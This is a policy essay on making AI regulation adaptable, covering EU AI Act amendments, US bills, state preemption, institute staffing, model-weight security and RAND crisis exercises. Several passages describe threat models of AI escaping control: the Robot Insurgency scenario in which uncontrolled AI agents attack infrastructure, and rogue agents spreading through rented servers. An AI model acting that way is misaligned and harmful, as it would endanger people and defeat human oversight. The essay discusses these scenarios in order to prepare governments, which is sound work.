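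In EU law, a *delegated act* is a measure the Commission uses to amend or supplement less essential parts of a law. The AI Act gives the Commission this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Either body can also block an individual act within three months, or six if it asks for more time. The US Congress can't copy this veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must pass a law to overturn an agency's decision.

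| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | Commission |
| Documents that model developers must keep | Commission |
| High-risk uses within areas the Act already lists, such as employment | Commission |
| New areas of high-risk use | Parliament and Council |
| Banned practices | Parliament and Council |
| Definition of a general-purpose AI model | Parliament and Council, though the Commission issues guidelines on its meaning |

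Winter and Bullock quote an assessment that the Act's "core definitional frameworks remain frozen". Definitions are the wrong part to freeze if the route to AGI changes. The Commission can move the compute threshold, but that won't help if the next dangerous system is not a general-purpose AI model. It could do more by rewriting its guidelines, which are the source of the emphasis on language, images and video, but guidelines do not bind the courts.

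A regulator may also leave a power unused. The Commission has been able to change the compute threshold since 2024 but has not done so.

### When a modified model counts as new

Winter and Bullock note that because the AI Act places its duties on models rather than companies, it is often unclear whether someone who changes a model has made a new one, with all the duties that follow, or only a new version. The AI Office can't change where the Act places these duties.

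The Commission's one-third rule, described earlier, gives outside modifiers a numerical threshold. But suppose a company downloads a model and trains it further every week, using 1% of the original compute each time. No single update comes near a third, but 34 together exceed it. Officials would have to decide whether to add the updates up. If they did, the company would become the provider of a new model in week 34, even though that week's update was no larger than the others.

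This problem will grow if systems keep learning after release. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that developers already update their models almost weekly, and that continual learning could make the idea of a single finished model outdated.

The FRONTIER Act gives the regulator 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification", but the bill itself describes such a modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. A system that picked up a dangerous skill from its users while the product stayed the same might not qualify. A test based on substantial changes in the system's abilities since its last assessment would work for more routes to AGI.

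### How Europe changed its timetable

The AI Act left much of the technical detail on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to European standards bodies. This was meant to keep the law adaptable, but the standards were late. Companies faced a deadline of August 2, 2026, without an agreed way to show that they complied.

The European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act on November 19, 2025, and the resulting *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption in 2024. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and AI built into regulated products such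 as medical devices has until August 2028, a year later than before. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

Eight months is quick for EU legislation, but at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the company would make about 16 months of ordinary progress in that time. The delay also shows that when a statute leaves detail to be set elsewhere, the duty can't work until somebody supplies that detail. A drafter can reduce this risk by including a simple default requirement that applies until the standards are ready.

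Reopening a law to fix one problem lets everyone ask for other changes. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a need lawmakers had not foreseen in 2024. It also weakened the duty to train staff in using AI. The Commission wanted to go further and stop requiring companies to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the Council refused. A revision by the Commission alone would have been faster and harder to stop.

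### Duties that start when a condition is met

An *if-then rule* is a duty that applies only once a stated condition is met. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus contained one. High-risk duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around.

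For AGI, the condition would usually be a sign of danger. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that certain capabilities or patterns of incidents should automatically trigger tighter access, independent review or suspension, but does not test the idea. The closest evidence of how such conditions work in practice comes from AI companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's dispute with METR over whether research had doubled in speed shows that even a numerical condition can be hard to apply.

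The worked example from earlier gives a rough idea of what such a rule is worth. When an agency had an 80% chance of noticing the danger and the government had a 50% chance of then passing a rule in time, *d* was 0.4 and capacity first cost 14.6. If the duty is already law, suppose the chance of acting in time rises to 90%, which makes *d* 0.72. The drawback is that drafters wrote the duty before anyone had seen the danger, so it fits only with chance *m*. The expected loss becomes

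1 + 0.2 × [0.72 × (10 + 100(1 − *m*)) + 0.28 × 100] + 0.8 = 8.84 + 14.4(1 − *m*)

This is less than 14.6 whenever *m* is above 0.6. A duty to stop and allow testing probably meets that standard, because it makes sense for almost any dangerous system, but a duty to install a particular safeguard may not meet it.

The rule should also name who decides whether the condition has been met and set a deadline for that decision. The condition should describe what a system does, such as breaking into a defended network, without mentioning how it learned to do it.

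### Letting companies choose the means

Under *management-based regulation*, the law states which risks a company must control, and the company writes its own plan for controlling them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all work largely this way. If a developer changes its learning method, the law can require a new plan without an amendment.

Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. It fails when companies write plans that nobody reads critically. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US regulator had approved a BP spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live there. The AI equivalent would be a safety plan that stayed the same after the developer switched to a new kind of learner.

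The FRONTIER Act guards against part of this. The regulator would set minimum requirements for safety plans and review them every year, and a developer that significantly changed its plan would have to publish a justification within 30 days. But the developer would only have to reconsider its plan once a year. A drafter could also require a developer to write a new plan before using systems that learn in a fundamentally different way.

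A *code of practice* explains in more detail how to meet such duties, and a regulator can rewrite it without new legislation. The EU's code for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 and appeared in July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies help draft such codes because they understand the systems best, but this also lets them steer the text toward what they already do. Civil society groups and independent scientists can counter this influence, but only if they have the money and time to take part in every revision.

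### Reviews, end dates and sandboxes

A review date requires somebody to look at a rule again, but not to change it. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits for common pollutants every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and kept it until 2008, when it adopted one ten times stricter after an environmental group sued and a court ordered a review. The act has let citizens bring such lawsuits since 1970, but this keeps reviews on schedule only if somebody sues promptly.

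The AI Act requires yearly reviews of its banned practices and its list of high-risk uses, and a broader evaluation by August 2028. The Omnibus refers to the review of banned practices when it explains the new ban. But the pressure to reopen the law came mainly from missing standards and from worried companies and governments, well before the broader evaluation was due.

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, but it does not guarantee a careful decision. The 2001 Patriot Act set 16 surveillance powers to expire in 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on many semiautomatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. For AI, a sunset clause suits intrusive emergency powers better than basic reporting duties, because a deadlocked legislature could let those duties lapse and leave the government without information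 just as a new route to AGI emerged.

In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one, but the Omnibus moved the deadline for this from August 2026 to August 2027. The Omnibus also created an EU-wide sandbox in which small companies have priority.

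That priority could be useful if the route to AGI changes, because a start-up with an unusual learning method would have a reason to show it to regulators early. They could then learn what new tests the system needs. But a sandbox is designed for products that might harm a few customers, and a system that could escape supervision needs much stronger containment. A company that fears what regulators might find can also stay out of the sandbox.

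### One national rule or many state rules

*Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law. One argument for it is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Winter and Bullock, who oppose early preemption, agree that only the federal government can realistically develop the capacity to regulate such models well. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). At a debate, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, complained of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they need to do so, and argued that such conflicts are hardest on small companies (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

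CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumes would follow preemption, so the figure adds little to the argument.

State laws on frontier AI safety differ much less than the number of bills suggests. Even a Utah bill that failed this year used the same compute and revenue tests as the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This similarity weakens both the industry's complaint about differing state laws and the argument by Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, that states are "laboratories of democracy". A start-up with a low-compute method would fall outside all of these laws. States would be better laboratories if some of them tried triggers based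 on spending or capability.

The main argument against removing state law before a federal rule exists is the risk of lock-in described earlier. Winter and Bullock add that Congress has never preempted nearly all state regulation of a new technology without first deciding on a federal approach. It usually replaces state duties in the same bill that creates federal ones. Even when it wants less regulation, as with airlines in 1978, it can first see which state rules cause trouble and remove those.

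The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ten-year moratorium on July 1, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Trump administration then tried methods that need no new statute. In December 2025, an executive order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original. Utah's bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote in opposition. Pressure can therefore lead states to give up options even when no court ruling or new federal statute requires it.

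Two House proposals would go further. A June draft would impose a three-year ban, renewable by Congress, on state laws governing how developers build models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The end date makes this ban easier to reverse than the moratorium, but Fiefia objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act would bar states, with no end date, from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets.

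The July text also leaves a gap in incident reporting, where a change in the route to AGI could matter most. It bars state incident-reporting rules aimed at anyone who builds an AI model, but requires federal reports only from developers above 10²⁶ operations. A start-up that lost control of a low-compute system would have no duty under the bill to tell the federal government, and its state could not pass a law aimed at AI developers to require a report.

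In November, Trahan outlined a version that would preempt only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to it by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers in January, but with 56 Senate seats they will be short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate and the 67 needed to override a veto. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and the accord he signed with AI companies in September is largely voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). As of early December, no federal statute has replaced the state laws.

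A federal minimum keeps the most options open. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, but Congress could reduce that burden by requiring all states to accept the same definitions and reporting form. The National Governors Association favors a related division, in which the federal government handles national and international risks and states govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Under either arrangement, states should be free to regulate developers that federal law doesn't cover.

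### Private regulators

Some authors want private organizations to do most of the adapting. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose *regulatory markets*, in which the government sets required outcomes and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must hire one. Ball would make the arrangement voluntary. A developer that accepted oversight from an approved private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, each with its own technical standards.

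A private regulator can hire new experts and replace its tests without waiting for a legislature. But the protection from lawsuits that Ball's scheme offers is worth little to a start-up with few assets to lose, so the scheme might not attract the companies most likely to introduce a new method. It also excludes physical systems such as robots, which matter for world models.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. Verifiers applying for a license would have to explain how their methods will keep up with technical change, and the regulator would revoke the license if new technology made those methods obsolete. This is the bill's best provision for dealing with a change in the route to AGI. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, praises the bill for not fixing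 one testing method in law. It also wants the government to be able to make companies close safety gaps earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal.

Verifiers could have a financial incentive to be lenient. Very few developers are large enough to need one, so a strict verifier could lose much of its income by losing a single client. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit willful misconduct, so the threat of losing a license would have to keep most of them honest. That requires a competent government office to supervise the private regulators, as Winter and Bullock point out about both earlier proposals.

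### Liability and insurance

The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely more on courts. Under his proposal, developers would pay for certain harms their systems caused, even if they had been careful. Courts could apply this rule to a system built with any learning method, because liability depends on what the system did. But no company could pay for the largest disasters, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

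Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer also risked a much larger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an uninsurable disaster costing $1 trillion, and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. To charge the developer for it through the smaller accidents, courts would have to add $10 billion in damages each time one happened. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the right figure would be $100 million. To set the damages, courts would therefore need to know the probability of disaster, which experts dispute.

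Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would help victims collect damages and give insurers a reason to inspect the systems. But insurers have no claims history for a new kind of learning system and might refuse to cover it. If developers can't release a system without insurance, that refusal would in effect ban a new route to AGI. The state would have to write the liability rule, set the minimum coverage and decide what happens when nobody offers a policy.

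### One clause drafted twice

The following clauses, both invented, have the same purpose. The first is rigid:

> A developer that trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP shall, before releasing it, test whether it can help a user make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and shall send the results to the Agency.

The second is revisable:

> 1. A covered developer shall assess whether each of its AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, using methods suited to how the system learns and acts, and shall send the results to the Agency. The developer shall do this before release, before extensive internal use, and whenever the system's abilities have changed substantially since the last assessment.
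> 2. A covered developer is one that has trained a system with more than 10²⁶ FLOP or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Agency may raise, lower or replace these tests by regulation to cover developers whose systems could cause catastrophic harm.
> 3. The Agency shall decide whether to change the tests once a year, and within 60 days of receiving evidence that an uncovered developer has a system that could cause catastrophic harm. If the Agency misses a deadline, anyone may ask a court to order a decision.
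> 4. A regulation that covers more developers takes effect after 30 days and expires after 18 months unless the legislature confirms it. A regulation that covers fewer developers takes effect 180 days after the Agency publishes its reasons.

| What happens | Rigid clause | Revisable clause |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer adopts a method that needs a thousandth of the compute | Its new models are probably exempt | Its spending keeps it covered |
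| A start-up spending $150 million a year builds a dangerous low-compute learner | Exempt | Covered about 90 days after the Agency receives evidence |
| A covered system keeps learning after release | One test, which goes out of date | A new assessment when its abilities change |
| A covered developer builds a robot that could cause a new kind of disaster | The required tests may miss it | The developer must find suitable tests |
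| Scaling continues until hundreds of ordinary models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP | All are covered until the legislature acts | The Agency can raise the threshold |

The rigid clause is easier to obey. A developer can tell from its order for chips whether the clause applies, while "suited to" and "changed substantially" will cause arguments until the Agency publishes examples. The 90-day figure also holds only if the Agency can skip the usual public comment period. The Agency could take comments during the following 18 months, but by then the start-up would already have had to comply.

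The revisable clause is also easier to weaken. An Agency too close to the industry could raise the thresholds until hardly anyone was covered, and the 180-day wait would only give opponents time to object. A legislature worried about this could require its own approval before any developer above the original thresholds becomes exempt, but the rule would then be slower to relax if scaling turned out to be harmless.

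Neither clause would cover Byrnes's small research group until somebody reported it. The revisable clause would then give the Agency 60 days to judge a kind of system it had never seen.

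## Building the staff, security and rehearsed plans

An agency can judge an unfamiliar system in 60 days only if it already employs people who know how to test one. US federal agencies take an average of about 100 days to fill a job, so an agency that began recruiting when the evidence arrived would still be hiring at the deadline. A shortage of skilled staff also weakens every other tool, because someone has to read the reports, notice when a threshold no longer fits and choose which research to fund.

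The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the US government's response in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release of Mythos, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Experts had been warning for over a year that models were close to this level.

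### Three public institutes

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that studies frontier models. The American one, known until recently as CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Part of a larger Commission department's budget |
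| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of the British total | More than 125 in 2025, only some of them working on general-purpose models |
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, without direct regulatory powers | A decision by the Commerce Secretary, without a statute | A Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act |
| Access to models | Before release, by agreement | By agreement | Can demand documents and access for testing, and can fine developers |

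Winter and Bullock wrote in April that Britain's AI Security Institute had roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but six to nine times would be more accurate. The institute reports £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 8.8 times the US center's appropriation, and 5.9 times its 2026 funding if we include that year's half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The gap may narrow, since a House bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center and the president has requested $27 million for 2027, which would cut the ratio to 3.3.

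IFP estimates that the US center needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the current $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people and no computing. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He withdrew an amendment for that amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that a House rule capped what the bill could authorize at $20 million.

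The center has problems besides money. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the center has had no permanent leader since, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for this to be reversed in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two former officials say the staff now report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear politics will alter its findings.

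The center's technical staff have a very good reputation, but nobody is required to act on their findings. As Transformer reports, they tested Anthropic's models days before the administration imposed export controls on those models, and the results seem to have had little effect on the decision. The British institute can't give orders either, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models, but haven't credited the US center with finding any.

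The House bill would establish the center in law, making it harder for an administration to abolish. A fixed term for the director and a right to publish would also protect the center's judgment. The European AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, but most frontier developers are in the United States, and the Office has trouble hiring people who could use those powers well.

### Hiring

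Private pay for top AI researchers can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and US hiring procedures are slow and outdated, as Winter and Bullock point out. In the EU, pressure to balance the nationalities of staff also slows hiring. Governments have several remedies, but none is enough alone.

*Special pay* helps a little. IFP's budget assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and IFP recommends using existing exceptions to pay senior researchers more. Doubling that salary for 20 people would cost about $3.9 million a year before overhead, which is a large part of the center's present appropriation but less than 5% of the budget IFP proposes. Even the doubled salary wouldn't match a frontier developer's offer, so a government also has to attract people with interesting work, early access to models and real influence on decisions,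 and removing a director after four days makes them harder to attract.

*Secondments* bring in people who don't want a government career. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, and Winter and Bullock would extend it to private companies. But someone on loan from one developer could learn another's secrets or go easy on a future employer. An agency can keep such people away from cases that involve their employer or its rivals, but the field has so few large companies that this rules out much of the work.

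A *reserve corps* would be a group of outside experts the government could call in during an emergency. It would cost little in ordinary years. But in a crisis the experts' employers would want them too, and an expert without a security clearance couldn't see classified evidence. The government would need to clear the members in advance, agree on terms with their employers and hold practice call-ups.

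These remedies also matter if the route to AGI changes, because an institute staffed entirely by experts on language models would be slow to understand anything else. It needs roboticists and a laboratory to test a world model that controls machines. A neuroscientist could help judge whether a paper on a brain-like algorithm is important enough to bring to a minister. Evaluating systems that learn from experience requires people who can build simulations and design repeated tests, and evaluating neurosymbolic systems requires logicians who can check what a proof covers.

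An institute could keep some of these experts on retainer instead of employing them all full time. Retaining 30 of them for ten days each would cost about $480,000 a year, based on IFP's full cost per employee spread over 220 working days. Even at triple that rate, or about $1.4 million, this would be a cheap hedge for a government.

IFP's own plan is less well suited to a change in the route to AGI. IFP expects most evaluations, once built, to run for many years without major updates, so that the engineers can move on to other work. But leading benchmarks already become outdated quickly, so the institute should keep some of those engineers available to build new evaluations.

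### Protecting weights and research secrets

Security keeps options open because the theft of a model's weights can't be undone. A developer that finds an unreleased model is dangerous can delay the release until defenders have prepared, but the delay achieves much less if a foreign government or a criminal group already has the weights. A thief can also remove the safeguards, and no law passed later in the developer's own country would reach the copy.

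Existing security standards are mostly voluntary or general. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues defined five levels of security, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations, and thought that reaching the highest level would require help from national security agencies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to state which attackers they are defending against. Neither requires a company to be able to stop a determined state. The US AI Action Plan acknowledges that the country needs more detailed standards.

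Winter and Bullock want the federal government to write voluntary standards for the whole supply chain, then make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Pentagon does for its suppliers' cybersecurity. They argue that spy agencies know more than any company about resisting foreign espionage and can warn companies what foreign governments are after. The funding condition would work well for large developers that want federal business. A start-up with no government customers could ignore it, so the government should also offer such companies free help.

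A different route to AGI would change what developers need to protect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the developer limits unexplained outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy the model, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. But a new learning algorithm might fit in a short document or in one employee's memory. A thief who stole the algorithm behind today's models would still need a data center to use it. The learner that Byrnes expects would not require one, so its algorithm would be the most important secret.

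Tight secrecy can keep out the evaluators and whistleblowers that governments rely on, and it gives a company an excuse to withhold embarrassing facts. A government that wants access to a company's secrets has to protect them at least as well as the company does, with its own secure rooms, isolated computers and records of who has read what.

### What happened when officials rehearsed

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), test how people would use these resources in a crisis. In each exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, usually playing the senior members of the US National Security Council. A facilitator acts as the national security adviser. The players discuss a first set of reports and recommend a response to the president, then receive news that usually makes the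 situation worse. Notetakers record what the players disagreed about and what they wished they had.

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to an essay by RAND's Girven. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the first published results, which came from six runs of the "Two Moonshots" scenario. Players first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked for direct government support.

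Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. The company had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and the players had no independent way to check. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, and to agree on a way of working with AI companies before it needed their help. Many recommended investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations. They also discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

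The players' views on the bigger choice depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage favored an aggressive response, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety would give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players couldn't settle these questions in two hours of argument. But a government could decide beforehand which tests a company's system must pass to be treated as AGI. This would remove at least one source of confusion.

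In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players learn a week later that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. Until then, they didn't know whether to prepare militarily against China, in case it was the attacker, or cooperate quickly with China to contain a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. They therefore looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that attackers might have compromised. They also wanted to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, but found that nobody had a plan for doing so.

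These exercises are better at finding missing preparations than at showing which policy works. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 players in total, 33 of them analysts and 17 current or former officials. Smith and colleagues plan to complete many more runs before judging which policies are best. The scenarios can also affect the results. In Two Moonshots, AGI comes from a huge state program or a leading company, so the players never had to deal with a small, unmonitored laboratory.

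Later exercises have covered a wider range of dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise co-hosted in spring 2025 by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. A government is more likely to fix the problems an exercise reveals if it takes part than if it only reads a think tank's report.

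### Riding out a surprise

The Two Moonshots players disagreed largely because some thought the first country to reach AGI would win permanently. Frelinger and Mueller argue that this belief is dangerous because it drives an all-out race. Their AGI Rideout strategy borrows from the Cold War, when the superpowers' nuclear rivalry became more stable partly because each side had weapons, especially on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack. Neither side could win by striking first, so neither had to act on every alarm.

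In the AI version, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack or accident would not stop its technological progress. It would also develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons changed, so that a rival would expect little gain from aggression. Resilience could mean spare computing capacity in several places, backup communications, and power and water systems that staff can run by hand. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

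The main alternative is a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects involved. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects this in favor of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A change in the route to AGI strengthens that case, because the new projects may be harder to find than a large data center. A state can't credibly threaten a project it doesn't know about, and it might attack the wrong one. Resilience measures such as backup power help wherever the danger comes from.

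Rideout depends on defenses that can deny a rival a decisive advantage. If AGI let one country disable another's forces within days, resilience might only delay defeat. Deterrence also works poorly against the attacker in Robot Insurgency, an AI whose motives nobody understands. Rideout is therefore a good strategy for rivalry between states, but a government still needs a separate plan for losing control of its own country's AI systems.

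### Filing plans in advance

Plans that look sensible separately can leave everyone waiting when they are combined. Suppose rogue agents spread through rented servers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to shut the servers down, the provider plans to wait for a government order, and the government agency plans to wait until the developer confirms the problem.

Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* to find such problems early:

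1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looking for gaps and conflicts, and suggests changes.
4. Exercises and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need updating.

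Many people could have access to the library, but access to the plans would be restricted. Organizations with good plans might get lighter regulation, public computing time or government contracts. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha thinks a basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, and could start in one country or between two allies.

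Mengesha acknowledges several weaknesses. The library might be too narrow to include the danger that matters, or so broad that nobody can prepare for everything in it. Organizations could file impressive plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, and officials might mistake a full registry for readiness. Companies might lobby for easy scenarios, and officials for ones that expand their powers. Developers also have a reason to resist specific plans, since vague ones leave them more room to bargain.

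Someone would also have to decide whether a trigger had been met, and bonds would make disputes like the one between Anthropic and METR more bitter by adding money to them. A government should probably start without bonds and use unannounced exercises to expose empty plans. The registry would also miss a start-up that nobody had invited to join, though agencies and cloud providers could still file plans for dealing with such a company.

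### A drill for two surprises

The following drill uses American law as of December 2026. Officials could run it in two hours. The days in the table are targets unless marked as legal deadlines.

In the first surprise, a California company with 30 employees and no revenue posts a video of a system that learns unfamiliar office and laboratory tasks about as quickly as a person does. The system used too little compute to meet any legal threshold.

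| By day | Who learns of it | What they can lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US center's duty officer, from the video or a tip | Call the founders and ask them to hold back the code. They can refuse |
| 3 | Experts on retainer and a government cybersecurity team | Test the system and help secure it, if the company consents |
| 7 | The national security adviser and the Commerce Secretary | Offer money and secure facilities. Commerce can require a license before the company sends unpublished technical details abroad |
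| 14 | Congressional leaders, allied institutes and the European Commission | Congress can issue subpoenas. Officials can share trade secrets with allies only if the company agrees. The Commission can act if the company offers a general-purpose model in the EU |
| 30 | Everyone above | Compare the results of an independent attempt to reproduce the system, and begin changing rules that failed to cover it |

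**Surprise 2.** A large developer in California tells the US center that AI now does 60% of its research from start to finish.

| By day | Who learns of it | What they can lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The duty officer and any evaluators inside the company | Ask how the company measured this. Evaluators can use only the access in their agreements |
| 3 | Technical staff and security agencies | Ask the company to log what its AI researchers do, and offer help against theft |
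| 7 | The national security adviser and the Commerce Secretary | Put the same questions to every other frontier developer. They can decline to answer |
| 15 | California's Office of Emergency Services, but only if a reportable incident has occurred (legal deadline) | Receive the report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if the company broke its own published safety framework |
| 30 | Congressional leaders and allied institutes | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas and plan joint tests |
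| About 90 | The Office of Emergency Services, through the company's regular summary of risks from internal use (legal deadline) | Compare the summary with what the company said on day 1 |

Without a voluntary report, the government might not get official notice of the second surprise until the summary at about 90 days. No law requires anyone to tell the government about the first surprise. Its opening days also matter more, because US export rules generally don't cover published technology and the Constitution makes it very hard for a court to block publication. Apart from export controls, nearly everything in the first seven days of both lists depends on consent, so the duty officer should know the companies' security staff before an emergency.

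The organizers should time each step and write down every question that nobody could answer. They might run the drill once on a weekend and once assuming that officials can't trust their ordinary email. If the participants spend the first hour deciding who is in charge, or discover that the only neuroscientist on the list has no security clearance, the agency has found a problem it can fix within months. It should then repeat the drill with different people, because a plan that depends on one experienced official will fail when that person leaves for a frontier developer.

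## Preparing powers to slow or stop development

In the drill for two surprises, officials needed a company's consent for nearly everything they could do in the first week. A *standby power* would let them act without that consent. It is a legal power created in advance by a legislature, and officials may use it only if a stated danger appears. It has to be strong enough to stop a dangerous project, but hard to use against a company just because a minister is displeased with it.

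### Why the option to pause can expire

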